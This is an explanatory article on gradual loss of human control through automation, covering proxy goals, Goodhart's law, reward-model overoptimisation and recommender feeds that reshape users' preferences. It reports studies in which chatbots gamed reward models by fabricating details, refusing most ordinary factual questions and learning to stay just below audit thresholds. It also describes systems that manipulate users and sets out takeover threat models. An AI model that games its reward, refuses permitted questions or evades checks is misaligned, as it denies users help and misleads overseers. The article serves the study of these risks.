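# Long-run loss of human control over society through automation

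## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Some researchers argue that automation, which moves work and decisions from people to machines, could slowly leave a society in a condition that nobody chose or can undo. This could result from many ordinary systems acting together, each useful to the firm or agency that runs it. The researchers call this gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence through many small steps, without any system seizing power. Human influence is the degree to which people's informed choices change what happens in society. Most writing on the dangers of automation has dealt instead with lost jobs or with a single powerful machine that its makers can no longer control.

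### The premises

The argument has five premises.

1. People give machines goals in the form of proxies. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people care about, such as clicks for satisfaction. This premise is about machines, and about how hard it is to write down a human purpose in a form that a machine can pursue.
2. Machines take over more and more decisions. Here the premise is about institutions: firms, banks, ministries and police forces choose to delegate, that is, to hand a decision to an automated system, with or without later review.
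3. The combined effects of those decisions reshape society in ways that no decision-maker intended. This too is about institutions, since the effects come from the way organisations interact.
4. People lose the means to understand or correct what is happening. Half of this premise concerns machines, which may be too fast or too complex to follow. The other half concerns institutions, which may no longer employ anyone able to step in.
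5. The loss becomes permanent. Whether it does depends on institutions, and on whether courts, elections or markets can still take decisions back.

The argument needs all five premises to hold. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about a 33% chance. Few people would deny that machines run on proxies or that firms delegate to them, so the dispute is mostly about whether people lose the means of correction, and whether that loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out a similar chain in which AI systems acquire authority over important matters, meaningful human agency erodes, the realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the disempowerment is then permanent. They hold that each link needs its own argument, and that evidence for one link does not support the whole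 chain.

### A city run on scores

An invented city shows how the premises fit together. Employers there rank job applicants with software that predicts how long each will stay. The bank lends according to a predicted chance of repayment. A news app orders stories by the clicks it expects, and the police send patrols wherever a program forecasts the most reported crime. Each of these systems is an automated agent, meaning software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little human direction at each step. The goal its owner sets is its objective, and in all four cases the objective is a proxy. Reported crime stands in for actual crime, and clicks stand in for how well informed readers are. If reported crime falls because residents have given up reporting it, the city has a case of over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that what it stood for gets worse.

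Suppose the four systems operate side by side. In one district, heavier patrols lead to more recorded offences. Applicants from that district have more arrests on file, so the hiring software ranks them lower and their incomes fall. The bank's program treats lower incomes as a greater risk, so the bank nearly stops lending there, and shops close. Readers elsewhere click on stories about the district, so the app shows them more of these stories, and those readers stop going there. Nobody decided that the district should decline. Each system's owner can point to a score that worked as intended. Each system may even have intent alignment, meaning it tries to do what the person or organisation it serves wants.

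Suppose the council wants to reverse this. The bank dismissed its loan officers years ago, the council's own information about the district comes from the same programs, and any employer who goes back to reading applications by hand pays more per hire than its rivals. This last obstacle is competitive pressure, the loss of market share or power that comes from keeping people in a decision when rivals do not. If going back becomes too difficult or damaging for anyone to manage, the city has reached lock-in.

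Cities had declining districts long before they had software, and a city with an appeals office, independent statistics and a few loan officers could stop the decline at several points. The argument's distinctive claim is that the city would also lose these means of stopping it.

### Control that nobody fully had

No mayor, party or class ever had complete control of such a city. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites Lee (2021) for a similar objection, that people cannot lose control because they never had it. The objection works against the idea that a single person or group controls society, but not against the claim that people have some control and could come to have less.

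Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not already certain to be met, and to reach them reliably. A person or group with control can choose goals and change them later. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles, which control theorists call requisite variety. Finally, the goals of their subordinate parts must not conflict too much with their own. Control in this sense always belongs to someone, at some level. A bank may control its losses well while its borrowers have lost control of where they can live. A city can lose control of one service but keep the power to replace it.

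Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because enough disruption can cause the loss. The definition also separates losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to get what people want, which writers on the subject often conflate. But Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have long been possible with systems far short of superintelligence (AI much more capable than people), so the phrase alone doesn't identify what would be new.

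It is more useful here to compare how readily an outcome would change if enough people came to want a different one and understood what they were asking for. In the older city, a strike, a lost election or a reluctant police sergeant could often change it. If the argument is right, such things would matter less and less. Power concentration is a separate matter because people would still run the city, even if control passed to a small group such as the bank's directors.

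### Butler and Wiener

The worry is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler (1863) described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than animals or plants. He expected machines to succeed mankind, and people to become to machines what dogs and horses are to people. He thought people would probably be better off that way than in their present wild state.

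The tone is mock-solemn (Butler imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), but his reasoning reappears in later work. He thought machines would treat people kindly because, until they could reproduce by themselves, they would need people to build, feed and repair them. *Darwin Among the Machines* ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Butler wrote that anyone who called this impossible was proving that servitude had already begun. But people cannot do without sewers or wheat either, and neither controls them. Dependence becomes a loss of control only when the thing people depend on also determines what they can choose.

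Nearly a century later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), took up Butler's prediction and explained how it could come true. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine can produce things its makers did not put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its play from the record of past games and, after ten to twenty hours of playing and training, could beat the person who had programmed it.

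Wiener's main argument is that a machine may finish its task long before people work out how it did so, which makes their criticism too late to matter. Having a switch to stop the machine is not enough, because the operator must also know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he does not feel where his limbs are. In another example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere once a machine has started must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

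By 1960 the argument included the dangers of badly chosen goals and of correction that comes too late, but applied them only to one machine at a time. Even Wiener's gravest case is a single machine that learns to fight from a war game with the wrong rules and wins on points at the cost of national survival.

### From one machine to a whole society

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, extended the worry to society at large. He argued that human deliberation about the future would lose influence to systems pursuing easily measured goals, as proxies stopped tracking what they stood for. Profit might no longer reflect value to consumers, for instance, or a reported sense of security might no longer reflect actual safety. He expected no clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. Andrew Critch (2021),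 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, emphasized competition. Like Christiano, he reasoned from imagined futures, in his case stories of a "production web" of automated companies in which no single agent, human or machine, causes the outcome.

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the argument its current name in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Christiano had described what might happen if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift out of human control even while each system follows its goals. They make six claims, summarized below.

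1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people do.
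5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse. Economic power, for instance, can buy influence over regulation.
6. If many of them drift together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

These claims deal less with how proxies fail than the five premises do, and more with why institutions have served people so far. The argument depends mainly on institutions' need for human labour and thought. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and economies need workers who are also customers. On this view, such needs have restrained rulers and firms even where votes and boycotts did not. Butler made the same point about machines that cannot yet reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the effect is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without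 it. That explains why people might overlook the safeguard, but it also means that nobody has measured how much it does.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, lists Krook and Kasirzadeh (both 2025) among other writers who have reached similar conclusions. Krook expects human autonomy to decline slowly and irrevocably, up to a tipping point at which AI systems run society and nobody challenges them.

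### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but have less and less influence over what happens. Wages fall towards zero as a share of national income, but households live on dividends, public transfers or a basic income, and rapid economic growth makes the change hard to notice. Elections continue, crime is low and services run well, while politicians rely on AI systems to draft legislation and even to tell them what the law is. The authors compare the effect on culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom now make more elaborate traditional art and keep stronger ties between tribes than before, although their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

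In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. This could happen economically if automated firms outbid households for scarce land, energy and raw materials. Necessities can then become unaffordable while total output grows, and supply chains that serve only people may shrink. It could happen politically if a state needed nobody's labour or consent and managed its citizens as a security risk.

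Relative loss does not automatically lead to absolute loss. A household with shares in a fast-growing economy could go on buying bread for a long time. For deprivation to become widespread, such holdings would have to shrink relative to prices, or the state would have to stop protecting them. Not everyone regards relative disempowerment as a disaster, either. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential in the economy, but allow that the cultural version is not obviously bad in itself. In *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, 80,000 Hours grants that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. It says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "permanent human disempowerment" only for cases where humanity loses both its influence over civilisation's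 long-term course and any realistic way of getting it back, even if people survive and prosper.

These outcomes also differ from the delegation under way in 2026 in being permanent. Chin and colleagues hold that today's far more limited systems can already cause individuals and groups to lose some control, and they note that Meta's 2026 safety policy lists autonomous AI research among the capabilities that could enable a larger loss. But the amount of work people hand to AI agents bears only on the premise that machines take over decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki look at whether people still have effective rights to decide, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. By that standard, a bank whose software makes nine in ten loans but whose officers can still overrule it has given up less control than a bank that has automated a third of its lending and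 dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work.

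## How pursuing measurable targets can work against what people want

A loan officer who can overrule the bank's software still needs to know when to do it. An officer who judges the software by its own score won't notice when that score stops tracking good loans. Christiano's *What failure looks like* is the best-known account of how society could come to rely on many such scores that no longer track what people want. Its first part starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others.

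### Goals that suit trial and error

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for whatever will win his vote. If the campaign instead wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, it can't quickly measure whether it has succeeded, so it has to understand why its help would lead to a good outcome. Christiano makes the same distinction between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well, and between wealth on paper and effective control over resources.

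Institutions already tend to pursue the measurable goal in each of these pairs. Christiano expects machine learning, in which software improves by adjusting itself to data or feedback, to widen the gap, because it can try an enormous number of strategies against any measure that gives quick results. For example, a program that picks headlines gets data on clicks within minutes but may never get data on whether readers understood the news better a year later.

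The proxies work at first. A firm usually raises its profits by selling things that people want, and a police force that receives fewer complaints has often treated people better. Christiano claims that as the search for ways to improve these measures continues, deceiving or pressuring people becomes easier than serving them. In his account, firms come to profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Legislators pass laws that only seem to address problems, while voters lose the ability to see the problems at all. Investors who want to use their profits to change the world are surrounded by advisers who merely persuade them that they have done so.

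Christiano does not estimate how far a proxy can be pursued before this happens. He expects people to succeed in patching their proxies for a while, until the patching becomes too complex for them. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) restates the argument, assuming that intent alignment remains unsolved. An intent-aligned system could treat a score as evidence of what its users want, and drop the score when it was misleading.

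### What happens to the things a target leaves out

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed it in monetary policy in the 1970s. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It also uses Manheim and Garrabrant's (2018) classification of four ways this happens. In the regressional case, picking the highest scorers also picks the lucky ones. In the extremal case, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores may not hold for extreme ones. In the causal case, the proxy may be correlated with the goal without causing it, so raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. In the adversarial case, people who know the rule may game it.

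Pursuing a target can help at first and then do harm, as a simple calculation shows. A repair workshop has up to 100 staff hours a week. Its manager counts the hours spent completing repairs, m, but nobody counts the hours spent checking them, q. The true value of the week's work is √m + √q, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before.

| Repair hours (m) | Checking hours (q) | True value |
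|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 10.95 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

The workshop begins with 40 idle hours. Using them for repairs raises both the measure and the true value. After that, each extra hour of repairs takes an hour from checking, so the true value falls while the measure keeps rising. The best split would have been 50 hours each, with a true value of 14.14. A manager who compares the week's true value with the starting point can easily miss the decline, because it will look no worse until the workshop is down to its last hour of checking.

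Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine increases that proxy as much as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included one, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

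That alone doesn't make people worse off. If an hour of checking were always worth as much as an hour of repairs, so that true value was m + q, the workshop would have gone from 60 to 100 by dropping its checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when a loss is certain. Their condition is that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states of the world at least that good must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, pursuing any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, provided at least one attribute it omits can fall far enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxies may not lead to this result.

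They also give a more concrete case that meets the condition. In it, the benefits of the attributes add up separately, and so do their costs. Each unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. These assumptions are familiar in economics and reasonable for many things people value.

The size of the loss depends on how bad the neglected thing can get. In the workshop the loss is small, because checking cannot fall below zero hours, and zero hours adds nothing. If unchecked brakes killed a customer, the loss would be far larger. The model also assumes that named and unnamed attributes always compete once resources run short, which is not always true. If careless repairs came back the following week, the workshop would lose output too, so measuring output would preserve some of the checking.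 A proxy is more dangerous when the damage from neglect arrives years later or falls on somebody else than when it soon lowers the score.

Besides leaving things out, a proxy can go wrong by rewarding a step toward the goal as well as the goal itself. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a large reward for the true goal and a small one for an intermediate step. Reaching the goal commits the system to a long stretch in an ordinary state, which lowers its average reward, so it gets more reward by staying at the intermediate step permanently. People make a similar mistake when they save for a house but come to value the savings for their own sake and never buy one.

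### Measuring the effect in language models

The most precise measurements of over-optimisation come from chatbots, because developers deliberately train them against a proxy. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. Asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its outputs. They could then optimise a chatbot's answers for a small model's score and check how the large model scored the same answers.

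The large model's score, treated as the true score, rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. When the small model picked the best of the chatbot's answers to each question, the true score followed the formula R = d(α − βd). Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. By this formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it on runs with up to 60,000. Training the chatbot by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it step by step towards higher scores, gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

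They also showed that random error in the proxy could not explain the fall by itself. Under their assumptions about the noise, random error only slows the true improvement, so the proxy must also have systematic errors for the true score to fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. The gap between the proxy and true scores was almost the same for a chatbot with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger chatbot exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one. This is weak evidence because it covers only two sizes, but it counts against the idea that a more capable system always exploits a given proxy more.

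Later work has found the effect in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and their revised formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. In a cruder failure, described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the chatbot kept apologising until its training collapsed.

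The most detailed recent experiments found a milder effect. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small open models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and measured how much of each gain in the proxy score had no matching gain in true quality, as scored by two larger reward models. The unmatched share was between 41% and 66% by the end of training, but true quality levelled off and hardly fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a standard training penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without this penalty, and when they varied it, it worked much like stopping the training early. So whether true quality levels off or declines depends partly on how far developers optimise the proxy score.

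In Wang and colleagues' study, over-optimisation worsened the faults that the proxy scores rewarded, but not those they merely failed to detect. Neither proxy checked facts. One gave high scores to confident detail, and the other to a show of diligence. Chatbots trained against the first invented details in 97% to 100% of questions about laws, towns and studies that do not exist, a modest increase from 83% and 95% before this training. The second proxy had a much larger effect. One chatbot went from leaving 10% of ordinary factual questions unanswered to 67%, and the other from 21% to 98%, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. Sycophancy, which here meant going along with a user's wrong answer, did not increase, because neither proxy gave higher scores for it.

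Nearly all of this work uses another model in place of human judgement, so the figures measure how far one proxy diverges from a better proxy. Each experiment also involves a single system and a single score. The experiments are strong evidence that the effect exists and give a rough idea of its shape, but they cannot show how large it is in a police force or a market.

### What people say about their feeds

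Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with an imaginary news feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The ranking program is set to maximize only two of these. Whichever two the designers choose, total value rises, levels off and then falls. The numbers are invented, but real feeds also rely on proxies. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would repost something or linger on it.

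Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking of posts with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, without being told which set each came from. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

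The posts the algorithm chose were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit that compares an effect with the ordinary spread of ratings). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about the other side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across all posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological list, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

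Here the proxy failed to serve its purpose in one area but roughly served it elsewhere. The audit is weaker evidence for Christiano's fuller story, in which continued pressure on the proxy makes things steadily worse, because it covers only a few weeks and one level of pressure. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It does not establish whether such feeds change anyone's attitudes over months.

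Asking people directly what they want did not solve everything either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty posts by that person's own answers, which produced a happier and less partisan selection. But the selection became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped posts from the reader's political opponents, and posts attacking those opponents were about as common as before. What people say they want is another proxy, and a poor one by some standards of good public debate. It is also harder to collect, because platforms record every click but rarely see people's stated preferences.

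### Whether people would notice and change the targets

George Dantzig, who invented the simplex method for solving optimisation problems in the 1940s, once used it on an early computer to plan his own diet. The plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he settled for a common-sense diet. Sceptics of Christiano's argument see this as the normal course of a new technology. In their view, people try it on everything, soon notice where it gives absurd answers, and keep it for the jobs it does well. They add that people still care about love and justice after decades of computing.

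Dantzig's case is only partly reassuring, because he could read the diet plan before following it. A learning system that ranks posts in a feed or sets a price acts before anyone reviews its decisions, and its mistakes are usually harder to notice than a tank of vinegar in a diet plan. Christiano's argument also concerns a time when such systems run most of the economy, and nothing comparable has happened before.

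Sceptics also pointed out at the end of the 2010s that firms had already deployed a good deal of machine learning, yet little of what Christiano described was visible. There is now better evidence of proxies diverging from what people want, but it is still limited to particular cases, and even some favourite examples can be disputed. Clarke cites predictive policing programs in the United States that are biased against people of colour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Clarke that people might not be losing what they want in this case, because they might on reflection prefer less crime with a biased program to more crime with biased officers. A proxy that leaves something out does harm in Christiano's sense only if people would reject the trade-off once they understood it.

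The usual argument for giving more weight to how easily a goal can be measured than to other limits of machine learning, such as its need for large amounts of data or its trouble with cause and effect, is that better systems will probably overcome those other limits, whereas even a very capable system learns from whatever signal of success its developers can supply. But human employees work from incomplete instructions too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the two cases and finds that people and machines differ in how they handle what the instructions leave out. People naturally count it against an action if their community regards it as wrong, while machines need technical tools to do the same. Whether machines widen the gap between easily measured goals and harder ones therefore depends partly on whether they acquire this habit and keep it under pressure. Learning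 from a vast amount of human writing may help language models acquire it, but the fabricated laws and towns in Wang and colleagues' experiments are a reason to doubt that they will always keep it.

People also need to see how a decision was made to notice problems with it. Clarke points out that people who tampered with the figures in CompStat, the New York police's crime statistics system, were eventually caught, and he suspects that machine learning would make such tampering harder to detect. Shah answered that researchers can inspect a program far more closely than a human brain, so replacing individual people with programs should make little difference, though replacing a whole institution with one program might. Another commenter objected that a newspaper editor can at least answer questions about why a story is on the front page, while such answers are hard to get from Facebook's ranking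 algorithm. The comparison with the editor seems more relevant to someone trying to find out why a feed or a lender treated them as it did.

If people do notice, changing the target can work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their result no longer holds if the person can regularly replace the proxy with one that names whatever matters most at that moment, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. If the machine might waste resources, the only strategy that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately. They also consider a machine that leaves every unnamed attribute unchanged, which avoids the problem in theory but requires the machine to protect things that nobody has listed.

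Experiments support a limited version of this optimism. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. It also reports that reward models that reason before giving a score do better in tests, but often do worse than other reward models once a chatbot trains against them. Wang and colleagues checked randomly chosen answers against the true score and penalised the chatbot for reward it had not earned. Checking 20% of answers with small penalties worked better than checking 2% with large ones, even though the expected penalty was the same, and rare, severe penalties were barely better than no checks. When the checks targeted suspicious answers, the researchers saw an early sign that chatbots learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered a check.

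Carl Shulman made a stronger case for correction in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He thinks the middle of Christiano's story is unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse things like the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano's median expectation is that people will solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Where they fail, he still expects them to prevent the most overt failures for a long time, such as a system tampering with its own sensors, because a weaker AI could recognise the early hints. In the remaining failures, everything on camera would still look fine, and humans couldn't understand the situation well enough to see what was wrong. Present systems can't easily settle this disagreement,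 since both men would expect people to catch the kinds of failures caught so far.

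## How automated systems change the people who judge them

To correct an automated system's target, people have to notice that its results differ from what they want. By then the system may have changed what they want, or what they believe about the results. For example, a reader's interests and opinions shift a little in response to the stories in her news feed. Engineers then train the next version of the feed on whether she clicks, lingers or subscribes. If she likes that version better, it may be partly because the earlier one changed her. Her approval is then weaker evidence that the feed serves her, and she is one of the people who would have to object if it didn't.

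Newspapers and advertisers have always shaped the tastes they cater to, so automated systems are not the first to change the people who judge them. This effect weakens human influence only if the changes are large and lasting, and if training rewards changes that people would reject once they understood them.

### Predictions that change their own data

Most machine-learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed source, unaffected by the choice of model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues drop this assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the predicted outcome. For instance, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

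They write θ for a model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people use the model, and ℓ for the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. They distinguish two properties that coincide when the data source is fixed.

- A model θ* is performatively stable if it minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z drawn from D(θ*). It fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining changes nothing.
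- A model is performatively optimal if it minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data drawn from D(θ). Here each candidate faces the data that its own use would produce.

A simple news feed shows the difference. This example adapts one about a biased coin from *Performative Prediction*, with invented numbers. On each visit, a reader picks either a politics story or a sports story. When the mix is even, she picks politics 60% of the time, and each extra percentage point of politics in the mix raises that figure by 0.3 points. The feed predicts how often she will pick politics and sets politics' share of the mix to that percentage. Engineers start with an even mix and retrain the feed every month.

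| Month | Politics in the mix | How often she picks politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Eventually | 64.3% | 64.3% |

The feed settles at the stable model, 64.3%, where its prediction is exactly right. Its data contain no sign of a fault, although the feed has changed her taste.

The stable model still doesn't have the lowest possible loss. Measured by squared error, its loss averages 0.2296 per pick, while a feed that always showed 75% politics would average 0.2250, the minimum for any mix. The reader would pick politics only 67.5% of the time, so 75% would be an overestimate, but that feed would make her choices more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. "Optimal" means only that the predictor has the lowest possible loss, which doesn't measure whether she is well informed or glad she opened the app.

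Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the feed, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.3, so the distance falls by 70% a month. A weak response also keeps the stable and optimal models close together.

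If the condition fails, retraining may run to an extreme or never settle. If an extra point of politics moved the reader's taste by more than a point, the share of politics would climb until she saw nothing else. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a case in which the predictions alternate forever because the outcome always contradicts them. This would happen with traffic forecasts for a road if drivers avoided it whenever an app predicted a jam and crowded onto it otherwise.

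Accuracy tests won't necessarily reveal any of this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a 2025 follow-up, shows how to find predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A lender or a feed can therefore predict very accurately partly because it helped cause the outcomes it predicted.

### When training rewards changing people

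Monthly retraining in the example never finds the 75% mix, because each round fits only the data already collected. A training method that compared the longer-run results of several feeds could find it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They point out that a recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score either by making better predictions or by changing its users to be more predictable. They call the incentive to change users hidden if training would not lead the system to act on it.

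In one test, a program guesses two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the best guess for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable next time. Programs trained in the ordinary way kept guessing zero. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer process that trained many programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. With large groups, the programs often came to guess less accurately now to make later guesses easier, although nobody had changed the definition of success.

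The same outer process, applied to a simulated news site, raised accuracy faster and made users' interests drift sooner and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems may not show the problem. But the researchers had built drift into the simulation, where showing a topic always raises interest in it, so they showed only that a change of training method can increase the drift. A firm that tries several versions of its feed on real users and keeps whichever holds them longest is selecting in a similar way. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none gained from its own changes. That worked in the simple tests but failed on the news site.

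Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) apply the concern to platforms that train for long-term engagement in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Such training rewards moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, perhaps because there is more content for them or because strong tastes bring more clicks. Ordinary engagement measures don't account for this change, so a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still score well if the person stayed engaged.

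Carroll and colleagues propose estimating, before release, how a recommender would change users' preferences. Designers would use records of past behaviour to train a model of how preferences change, then simulate the new recommender on that model. They would compare the result with how preferences would move under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. In a simulated test, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards one spot. A short-sighted recommender, which optimised only for immediate results, did the same to a lesser degree. By the researchers' measure, the reinforcement-learning recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for shifting preferences.

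A large gap from the random baseline is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove manipulation, since someone who discovered jazz through a good recommender would show a gap too. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind happens in practice.

### Field experiments on feeds and attitudes

Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter's ranking did not establish whether a feed changes anyone's attitudes over months. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram had suggested that feeds make little difference. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), one team reduced how much users saw from politically like-minded sources and another reduced reshared posts, but neither change made opinions less polarised.

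In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used the platform more and moved towards conservative positions, especially on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation (dislike of political opponents).

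X's algorithm promoted conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia, and users who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists. People still see posts from the accounts they follow in a chronological feed, which may be why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. This would also help explain the results from Facebook and Instagram. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that the X study had 4,965 participants and notes that the Facebook and Instagram experiments could not show whether earlier exposure had already shaped people's views.

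The result exposes a gap in the theory of performative prediction, which assumes that a given model always produces the same data. In the invented feed, returning to an even mix immediately returns the reader's taste to 60%, but on X, removing the algorithm did not undo its apparent effect on attitudes. If past exposure has lasting effects on real users, restoring an old system may not return their judgments to what they were.

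The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change people in ways that last. It doesn't show that training rewarded the change, since a feed could push users to the political right without making them easier to please. It also covered only one platform under one owner.

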